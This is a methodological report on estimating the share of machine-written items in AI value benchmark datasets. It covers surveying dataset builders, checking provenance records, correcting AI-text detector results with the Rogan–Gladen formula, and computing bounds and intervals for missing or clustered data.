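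All four teams asked for more than an auditor would. Sharing patients' data can raise legal problems, and finding old results takes time, whereas a dataset's builder could say in two lines who wrote the scenarios. Only six of the brain-imaging requests asked for a simple clarification, too few to show how often authors answer a short factual question. If builders gave usable answers at the rates in the first two rows, writing to the builders of the 15 recent value datasets in Röttger's catalogue would settle the question for about three or four of them.

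How the auditor contacts authors affects the odds of a reply. Müller and colleagues found that these odds were about eight times as high when a team member knew the author. The odds were less than half as high when the request went to the address printed in the paper rather than to another, often newer, address. The odds of getting useful information fell by about 11 percent with each year since publication. Reminders raised the response rate only from 44 to 52 percent. In the liver study, however, 18 of the 28 authors who sent data did so only after one or two reminders. That team sent the first reminder after about a week and the second about two weeks later, while Müller and colleagues usually waited one to three months. Prompt reminders may work better, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

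### The licence requests in SafetyPrompts

The *SafetyPrompts* team (Röttger and colleagues) is the only one known to have contacted many builders of safety and value datasets. It encouraged the builders of every dataset without a licence to add one, and at least five did. The team doesn't say how many builders it contacted, but 15 datasets still had no licence when the review closed. If exactly five datasets had gained one, the team contacted the builders of about 20 and succeeded with a quarter of them.

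This suggests that some builders in this field read such emails and will act on a small request. It doesn't give a response rate, because authors may have replied without adding a licence. It is also weak evidence of how builders would answer a question about machine authorship. Adding a licence makes a dataset more useful, while admitting that GPT-3.5 wrote the scenarios could make a benchmark look worse. An auditor can also easily see whether a licence was added, but may have no way to check a builder's claim to have written all the items.

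### Who stays silent

If builders of heavily machine-made datasets reply less often than others, the replies will understate the machine-made share. Suppose 40 of 100 datasets are mostly machine-made, and a quarter of their builders reply, compared with half of the other builders. The auditor receives 10 replies about mostly machine-made datasets and 30 about the rest, and so estimates the share at 25 percent instead of 40.

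Nobody has measured whether this happens. In the liver study, authors whose published data contained discrepancies were as likely to help as authors who had left the data out, which is a little reassuring. The bias could even run the other way, because someone who generated a dataset with a script can answer in one line, while someone who coordinated a dozen volunteer writers may need to look through old spreadsheets.

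An auditor could test for the bias by also writing to builders whose methods are already known, such as those of MoralChoice and ETHICS. If builders who openly used models replied as often as those who did not, the bias would at least not come from the extra work of answering. The replies would also show how accurately builders remember what they did. The test would not show how often builders reply when they have deliberately left machine authorship out of their papers.

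### Whether the answers are honest

Researchers seldom disclose that they used a language model. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1 percent) that disclosed using AI for writing. For early 2025, they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. This ratio is rough because their method estimates the machine-written share of a large body of text, not the number of papers containing such text. About 70 percent of the journals they studied required disclosure, and two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from journals with a policy, so the policies seem to have made little difference.

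Some papers may not mention machine-written content only because nobody asked about it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) counts disclosures of AI use in 3.7 percent of engineering articles from 2025. These are concentrated in journals published by Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration. An auditor who asks directly could therefore learn of machine-written content that a paper doesn't mention.

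In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 researchers how necessary it is to disclose AI use for each of 21 tasks. Generating synthetic datasets had the highest average rating, 4.02 out of 5. They then examined 13,867 disclosure statements from ICLR 2026 and EMNLP 2025. Only 2.1 percent of the ICLR statements and 2.5 percent of the EMNLP statements mentioned synthetic datasets, while 96.5 and 81.4 percent mentioned editing the paper. A paper's AI statement is therefore a poor place to look for the origin of its items. The low percentages don't prove that anyone hid a synthetic dataset, since most papers don't introduce one and those that do may describe it in the methods section.

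Some statements about model use may not describe what the authors did. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions. It says that a model only polished the writing and had no part in the research methodology. A builder who pasted it into a benchmark paper might never have considered whether it was true of the benchmark's scenarios.

People outside research also seem to underreport their AI use. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 users said they had ever hidden their use from someone. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own use and their peers'. Almost 90 percent said that others used AI, about 30 percentage points more than said so of themselves, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. KQED notes that the students may have underreported their own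 use, overestimated their peers', or both. An auditor could likewise ask builders how common unreported machine text is in benchmarks like theirs. The answers might reveal a problem across the field, but they wouldn't show which datasets are affected.

Even so, authors who answer truthfully can reveal language model use that a detector misses. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged only 40 percent of the papers in the medical journal JAMA Network Open whose authors said they had used a language model. Some of those authors may have used the model too lightly to reach the detector's threshold.

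### How to word the question

"Did you use AI to create your benchmark?" is a bad question because people disagree about what it covers. Researchers surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi thought disclosure was less necessary when a person closely supervised the model, and more necessary when the model did most of the work. A builder who reviewed every generated scenario could honestly believe that people created the dataset, although this report counts all its items as machine-written.

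Dataset authors may also report only the more respectable uses when asked. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* observes that researchers seem more willing to disclose copyediting than text generation. It recommends requiring a declaration from everyone, including those who used no tools, as journals do for conflicts of interest.

An auditor can follow the same principle by asking every builder for numbers, with questions such as "Of the 1,200 published scenarios, how many did a person write without a language model, how many did a model draft, and how many of those drafts did a person change?" The auditor should ask separately about the labels, the model version and any borrowed items. Builders should be able to answer "I don't know", because otherwise they may guess. It also helps to ask for the script or raw output behind each answer. Nobody appears to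 have tested such wordings on dataset builders, so the auditor should try them on builders whose methods are known before writing to the rest.

### What the files can show

The released files may already contain the answer, so it makes sense to inspect them before writing to anyone. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of AI papers that released both code and data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. Only 4 percent released neither.

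The most useful record is a column giving each item's origin. MoralChoice has one, so an auditor can count the handwritten scenarios in the final set and replace the range of 93 to 100 percent with a single figure. Some files contain less deliberate traces, such as a model's name in a file name or the token counts that an API (the interface programs use to call a model) returns with each answer.

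A generation script usually names the model and contains the prompt, which shows what the model was told to write and whether it was given human-written examples. An auditor can also run the prompt to produce machine text for calibrating a detector. But a script doesn't prove that the published items came from it, since builders may have changed the prompt, switched models or rewritten the output. The auditor should check that the items match the format specified in the prompt and that the script's output files, if any survive, contain the published text.

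GitHub and Hugging Face also keep a history of changes to each file. If the builders uploaded raw output and later replaced it with a corrected version, the auditor can see how many items people changed and by how much. Upload dates can rule out some generators, because an item that was online in 2021 can't have come from GPT-4. Many builders upload only the finished dataset, though, and then the auditor can't learn from the history how they made it.

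Dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany datasets on Hugging Face, can include one field for who produced the text and another for who produced the annotations. Both fields accept "machine-generated" as a value, so a card can record the source of items and labels separately. Builders fill in these fields voluntarily, and a blank field is not evidence of human authorship. Records can be incomplete even for data known to be synthetic. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) reports an audit of synthetic speech data in which records of earlier steps were missing.

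### How far to trust the records

The best evidence on the quality of such records comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), in which researchers and legal experts audited 1,858 datasets from 44 collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. They traced each dataset through its hosting pages and paper to its original sources, and recorded whether its text came from a model. They also compared the licence they found with the one listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

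GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. The auditors traced the sources and found licences for all but about 30 percent. The sites' entries differed from the audit's for 57 percent of datasets on GitHub, 65 percent on Hugging Face and 46 percent on Papers with Code, mostly because the sites listed no licence. Where a site did list a licence, the audit's counts imply that the type was wrong for 33 percent of datasets on GitHub, 54 percent on Hugging Face and 14 percent on Papers with Code. A common mistake was to treat the licence for a project's code as the licence for its data.

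These licence errors are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of origin records. Choosing a licence takes some legal knowledge, whereas dataset builders usually know whether they used GPT-4. But the same volunteers often record both, and both can get lost when someone repackages a dataset. Even if a dataset's card describes its text as human-written, the auditor should trace the text to its source.

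Longpre, Mahari and colleagues classed 45.5 percent of datasets with non-commercial or academic-only licences as synthetic, compared with about 13 percent of commercially usable datasets and 14 percent of those without a licence. Weighted by group size, these figures put the synthetic share of all the datasets at about 21 percent. The link between restrictive licences and synthetic data comes partly from how the auditors defined the categories, because they counted OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. A restrictive licence may therefore be a weaker clue to machine authorship than the figures suggest. The overall share also depends on what counts as one dataset, because five of the 44 collections supply 92 percent of the datasets.

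A later audit by the Initiative covered 3,717 text datasets, as well as speech and video. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that synthetic text grew faster than text from any other source, from less than a thousandth of the amount of encyclopedia text in 2020 to a tenth in 2024. The most common generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", used for 15.0 percent of synthetic datasets, followed by GPT-4 at 14.4 percent. Even careful tracing therefore often fails to identify the version, which an auditor needs to choose suitable reference texts for stylistic analysis.

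*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used these records to leave out datasets with model-generated text. An auditor could also use them to look up the sources of borrowed items. The Initiative's percentages are less useful for a value audit because they describe training data, which developers need in much larger quantities than test questions. Synthetic datasets also less often include classification tasks, which most resemble moral items with fixed answers. Longpre, Singh and colleagues found these tasks in 66 percent of synthetic datasets and 88 percent of the others.

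## Calculating a share from imperfect evidence

After reading the papers, running a detector and writing to the builders, an auditor still has to estimate the machine-written share. Some papers report machine-written items, some report human authors, and others don't include this information. The detector has flagged some human-written items and missed some machine-written ones. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is, because tests make mistakes and many people are never tested. Their methods can be used here with almost no changes.

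### Correcting the flagged share

A detector flags the machine-written items that it catches and the human-written items that it mistakes for them. If θ is the true machine-written share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the expected flagged share *p* is

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp}) = \theta\,(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1) + (1-\text{Sp}).$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}.$$

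The one-word formula for estimating a machine-written share is the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the word's frequency in human text as the false positive rate and its frequency in machine text as the sensitivity. Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

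Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 12 percent of items. With these invented numbers, the estimated share of machine-written items depends heavily on the detector's specificity.

| Specificity | Human items wrongly flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 13.9% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 9.3% |
| 0.88 | 12% | 0% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. With a specificity of 0.95, lowering the sensitivity to 0.70 gives an estimate of 10.8 percent, and raising it to 0.90 gives 8.2 percent. When the share is low, nearly all the items are human-written, so the false positive rate applies to nearly all of them. A small error in the specificity shifts the estimate by (1 − θ)/(Se + Sp − 1) times that error, while an error in the sensitivity shifts it by only θ/(Se + Sp − 1) times. At a share of 9.3 percent, an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the estimate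 by 1.2 points, and the same error in the sensitivity shifts it by about 0.1. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, though, false positives and missed machine-written items cancel out at a true share of 20 percent, and above that the flagged share is too low.

A study of coronavirus infections shows what can happen when researchers underestimate this problem. In April 2020, a team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5 percent) tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5 to 4.2 percent had been infected. In earlier trials, the test had wrongly flagged only two of 401 people known to be negative. But that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.8 percent, which would account for every positive test. In *Bayesian analysis of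 tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) included this uncertainty but did not adjust for population, and estimated that 0 to 1.8 percent had been infected.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

The auditor estimates the specificity from *m*<sub>H</sub> items known to be human-written and the sensitivity from *m*<sub>M</sub> items known to be machine-written, then runs the detector on *n* items of unknown origin. All three samples add uncertainty. According to Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the variance of the corrected share is

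$$\frac{1}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_H} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_M}\right].$$

Suppose that the detector in the invented example has a specificity of 0.95 and that the auditor ran it on 2,000 items.

| Known items used for calibration | 95 percent interval around 9.3 percent |
|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 7.4% to 11.2% |
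| 200 human, 200 machine | 5.2% to 13.5% |
| 200 human, 1,000 machine | 5.2% to 13.5% |
| 1,000 human, 200 machine | 6.7% to 11.9% |

Adding 800 machine-written items to the calibration set barely changes the length of the interval, while adding 800 human-written ones shortens it by more than a third. In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80 percent of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

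Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derived a rule for dividing a limited calibration set when both error rates are small. In the invented audit, the rule gives 3.7 human items for every machine item, while minimising the variance directly gives about five. The two results differ because an error rate of 20 percent isn't really small. The paper also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

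*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is small. This is a serious problem for short moral items, because the denominator is only 0.17 at the rates Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars on 50-token texts. If Binoculars flagged 84 of 1,000 such items, the corrected share would be 20 percent with a specificity of 0.95, but 15 percent with 0.94 and 24 percent with 0.96. For web pages, Visokay and colleagues fitted a model that put Binoculars' denominator close to zero, which means that its flags carried almost no information.

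*Catching One in Five* (2026) warns that the true share could be substantial even if an insensitive detector flags nothing. If a detector with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.20 flags none of 100 items, the expected flagged share could still be as high as 3 percent, so the true share could be as high as 15 percent. A flagged share below the false positive rate makes the formula's estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable as long as the auditor also reports the upper limit.

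The error rates and the flagged share must also refer to the same unit. Suppose an auditor counts a dataset as containing machine-written items if the detector flags at least one of them. With a false positive rate of 1 percent per item and independent errors, the auditor would wrongly count 99 percent of entirely human-written datasets with 500 items.

### Whether the error rates carry over

The detector must make errors at the same rates on the calibration items and the audited items, but the two sets don't need to have the same machine-written share. Lee and colleagues show that some other corrections do need the shares to match. One such correction subtracts the flagged share from the true share in the calibration set and adds the difference to the audited result. If half the calibration items are machine-written, the detector in the invented audit flags 42.5 percent of them, 7.5 points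 too few. Adding 7.5 points to the audited 12 percent gives 19.5 percent, about twice the correct figure of 9.3 percent.

Error rates often differ from one kind of text to another. Visokay and colleagues found that a threshold that wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of older English-only web pages flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual ones. Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating error rates separately for groups where the rates differ, then correcting each group's estimate before combining the groups. For a value audit, the groups could be short and long items, or templated and free text.

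Even then, the audited dataset may differ from every calibration dataset. Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this by letting the antibody test's error rates vary between studies. They had 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity. With weak assumptions about how much the rates varied, the estimated share of infected people ranged from 0 to 16 percent; when they assumed little variation, it ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 percent. An auditor who calibrates a detector's sensitivity on MoralChoice, AMAeval and Right vs. Right also has only three datasets from which to estimate its sensitivity on a fourth.

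### Bounds for undisclosed origin

Suppose that an auditor reviews 60 datasets. The papers report machine-written items for 20 of them and only human authors for 25, and the other 15 don't say. If none of these 15 contains machine-written items, the dataset share is 20/60, or 33 percent. If all of them do, it is 35/60, or 58 percent. With *a* reports of machine-written items, *s* silent datasets and *N* datasets in total,

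$$\frac{a}{N} \le \theta \le \frac{a+s}{N}.$$

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reviews the economic research on bounds like these. The width of the range equals the missing fraction, *s*/*N*. Reviewing 600 datasets instead of 60 wouldn't narrow it if a quarter of the papers still lacked the information, but replies from builders would. If nine of the 15 builders reply and six of them report machine-written items, 26 datasets have machine-written items, 28 don't and six are unknown, so the range becomes 43 to 53 percent.

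A common shortcut is to drop datasets whose papers don't report who wrote the items. In the invented audit, this gives 20/45, or 44 percent, before the builders' replies. The shortcut assumes that whether builders report who wrote their items is unrelated to who wrote them, and Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Six of the nine builders who replied had used machine-written items, compared with 20 of the 45 whose papers gave an answer. Nine replies are too few to prove anything, but they don't support the assumption.

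A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) assumes that untested people were infected with the coronavirus no more often than tested people. An auditor could assume that the six remaining datasets contain machine-written items at least as often as the 54 known ones, which gives a range of 48 to 53 percent. The opposite assumption gives 43 to 48 percent, so the auditor needs a good reason to choose either one.

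*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows that bounds narrow if some answers are known to be missing for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as careless record keeping. If four of the six emails bounced, the auditor could leave those datasets out and get a range of 26/56 to 28/56, or 46 to 50 percent. But old addresses fail more often, and old datasets are more likely to be human-written, so calculating the range separately for each publication year would be safer.

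### When reports of human authorship are wrong

These bounds assume that every report is correct. Builders have little reason to claim falsely that a language model wrote their items, but they may not know that their crowd workers used one. Manski and Molinari dealt with a similar imbalance, since positive coronavirus tests were almost always right but negative ones were often wrong. If up to a fraction *e* of the 28 reports of human authorship are wrong, the upper bound becomes

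$$\theta \le \frac{26 + 6 + 28e}{60}.$$

| Human reports that may be wrong | Range for the dataset share |
|---|---|
| None | 43% to 53% |
| Up to 10% | 43% to 58% |
| Up to 25% | 43% to 65% |
| Up to 50% | 43% to 77% |

The lower bound rises only if the auditor is confident that some of the reports are wrong. If at least 10 percent of them are wrong, the bound rises to 48 percent.

The dataset share is especially vulnerable to this error because a single machine-written item makes a dataset count. Among several thousand scenarios crowdsourced since 2023, at least one very likely contains an answer pasted from a chatbot. The auditor could count only datasets above a minimum, such as 5 percent machine-written items, or also report the item share, which a few pasted scenarios would barely change.

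Realistic bounds can be very wide. Manski and Molinari could say only that between 0.1 and 51.7 percent of people in Illinois had been infected with COVID-19 by April 6, 2020. They argue that such a range is still more informative than an exact figure that depends on an unjustified assumption.

### Choosing datasets and items

The range of 43 to 53 percent describes the 60 datasets in the invented audit. If these are all the value datasets that meet the auditor's criteria, there is no sampling error. If they are a random sample from a much larger population, sampling error widens the range to about 31 to 66 percent. If they are the datasets that a keyword search found, no formula can measure how well they represent the rest.

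The choice of formula for a confidence interval also matters when the sample is small. Two of the 15 value datasets from 2023 and 2024 in Röttger's catalogue are coded as machine-written. If the 15 were a random sample, the usual normal approximation would give an interval of −4 to 31 percent, which includes impossible negative shares, while an exact calculation would give 2 to 40 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes similar failures in benchmark scores and recommends Bayesian methods for small or clustered samples.

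Clustering matters because items from the same dataset usually have the same origin. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss of information as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives as

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1),$$

where *n̄* is the average number of sampled items per dataset and ρ measures how alike the items in a dataset are, from 0 (no more than items from different datasets) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and the true share is 30 percent.

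| Sample of 1,000 items | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from each of 20 datasets | 40.2 | 25 | ±18 points |
| 10 from each of 100 datasets | 8.2 | 122 | ±8 points |
| If all items were independent | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

Sampling a few items from many datasets is therefore much better than sampling many items from a few. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect in model scores. Allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

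*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a way to calculate an interval that accounts for both clustering and uncertain error rates. The auditor draws whole datasets at random with replacement, as many as the original sample had, and calculates their flagged share. The auditor then draws new values for the sensitivity and specificity, consistent with the calibration results, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. The auditor repeats these steps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. With few datasets, even this interval may be too narrow. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for a related method.

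### Large datasets and popular ones

A large dataset of unknown origin can make the item share almost meaningless. Suppose one dataset has 90,000 items and nine others have 1,000 each. Five of the small ones are entirely machine-written, and people wrote the other four. If people also wrote the large one, the item share is 5 percent. If its paper doesn't say who wrote it, the item share could be anywhere from 5 to 96 percent, while the dataset share could only be between 50 and 60 percent. The auditor should investigate the largest datasets first and report the item share with and without them.

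A random sample of datasets could easily miss the few that matter most. To avoid this problem, Visokay and colleagues included all of the best-connected websites and a sample of the others, then weighted each group by its true size. An auditor could do the same with popular benchmarks. Suppose there are 200 value datasets. The auditor checks all of the 20 most popular and finds that two are machine-written, then checks a random 45 of the other 180 and finds that 27 are machine-written. Each of the 45 represents four datasets, so the estimated share of machine-written datasets is (2 + 4 × 27)/200, or 55 percent. Pooling the 65 checked datasets without weighting them would give 45 percent.

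Weighting by use can change the result even more. If the 20 popular datasets account for 80 percent of evaluations, and datasets within each group are used equally, the share weighted by use is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 20 percent. Similarly, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but only 12 percent of pages on the best-connected sites did.

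### When agreement counts

A second detection method adds evidence only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose that 10 percent of items are machine-written and that two detectors each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. If one detector flags an item, the probability that a machine wrote it rises to 64 percent. If both flag it, the probability is 97 percent when their errors are independent, 75 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and still 64 percent when they always make the same errors.

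*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a case in which detectors shared errors. Researchers ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the average false positive rate was 61.3 percent. If the errors had been independent, all seven detectors would have flagged at most three of the same essays. They all flagged 18, so even a unanimous verdict was wrong for about a fifth of the essays.

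In tests by Visokay and colleagues, the misses of Binoculars and the open version of Pangram had a correlation of 0.27. An item that both detectors miss looks more human than it should, which makes the estimated share too low. Repeating one method adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten judgments of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments.

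| Methods that agree | Mistake they could share |
|---|---|
| The paper and the builder's reply | The builder doesn't know that workers used a chatbot |
| A person and a model reading the same paper | The paper is vague |
| Two detectors from one company | The training data lacked this kind of text |
| A detector and word frequencies | The format or topic resembles machine text |
| A detector and records of pasting | Workers pasted in human text that the detector wrongly flagged |

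The last pair offers the strongest support because one method examines the text and the other the worker's behaviour.

Some statistical models combine several imperfect tests to estimate both the share and the tests' error rates, without any items of known origin. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) notes that the simplest of these models assume the tests' errors are independent. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) warns that this assumption is often untenable, and that a test's measured accuracy is misleading if the reference is imperfect.

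That warning applies to auditors who calibrate a detector on datasets that are only reported to be human-written. Suppose that a machine wrote 10 percent of the items in such a dataset. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.99 would flag 8.9 percent of them, so its specificity would appear to be 0.91. If the detector then flagged 12 percent of another dataset, the auditor would estimate a machine-written share of 4 percent instead of 14 percent. Auditors can avoid this problem by calibrating on items written before capable text generators existed.

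### When the paper and the detector disagree

Suppose a paper reports that humans wrote all 1,000 items in its dataset, but a detector flags 40 percent of them. If the detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share is about 47 percent. Averaging this with the paper's 0 percent would give a figure that neither source supports. It is better to find out which one is wrong, starting with the easiest checks.

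1. Check the dates. If the items were online before capable text generators existed, the flags are false positives.
2. Check the definition. The builders may describe items as human-written even though a model polished or translated them. In that case there may be no conflict about the facts, and the auditor applies the audit's own definition.
3. See where the flags fall. If most of them are on items from a few crowd workers, those workers probably used a chatbot. If they follow a template or a topic, the detector may be reacting to that instead.
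4. Measure the false positive rate on the same kind of text. The auditor can have people write 100 new items in the same format under supervision. If the detector flags five, the estimate of 47 percent stands. If it flags 38, the corrected share falls to about 5 percent, with an interval that includes zero.
5. Look for evidence of a different kind, such as a generation script, earlier versions of the files or records of pasting.
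6. Send the builders the flagged items and ask how each was made.

If the conflict remains, the auditor should move the dataset from "human" to "unknown" and recalculate the bounds. In the audit of 60 datasets, this raises the upper bound by 1.7 percentage points and leaves the lower bound unchanged. For the item share, the dataset would contribute between 0 and 470 machine-written items, or more if the auditor includes the interval around 47 percent.

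If a paper reports that GPT-4 wrote every item but a detector flags only 20 percent of them, the paper is almost certainly right. Detectors often miss short or edited text, and the benchmark's builders would gain nothing by falsely reporting that a model wrote the items. The auditor should count all the items as machine-written and use them to measure the detector's sensitivity.
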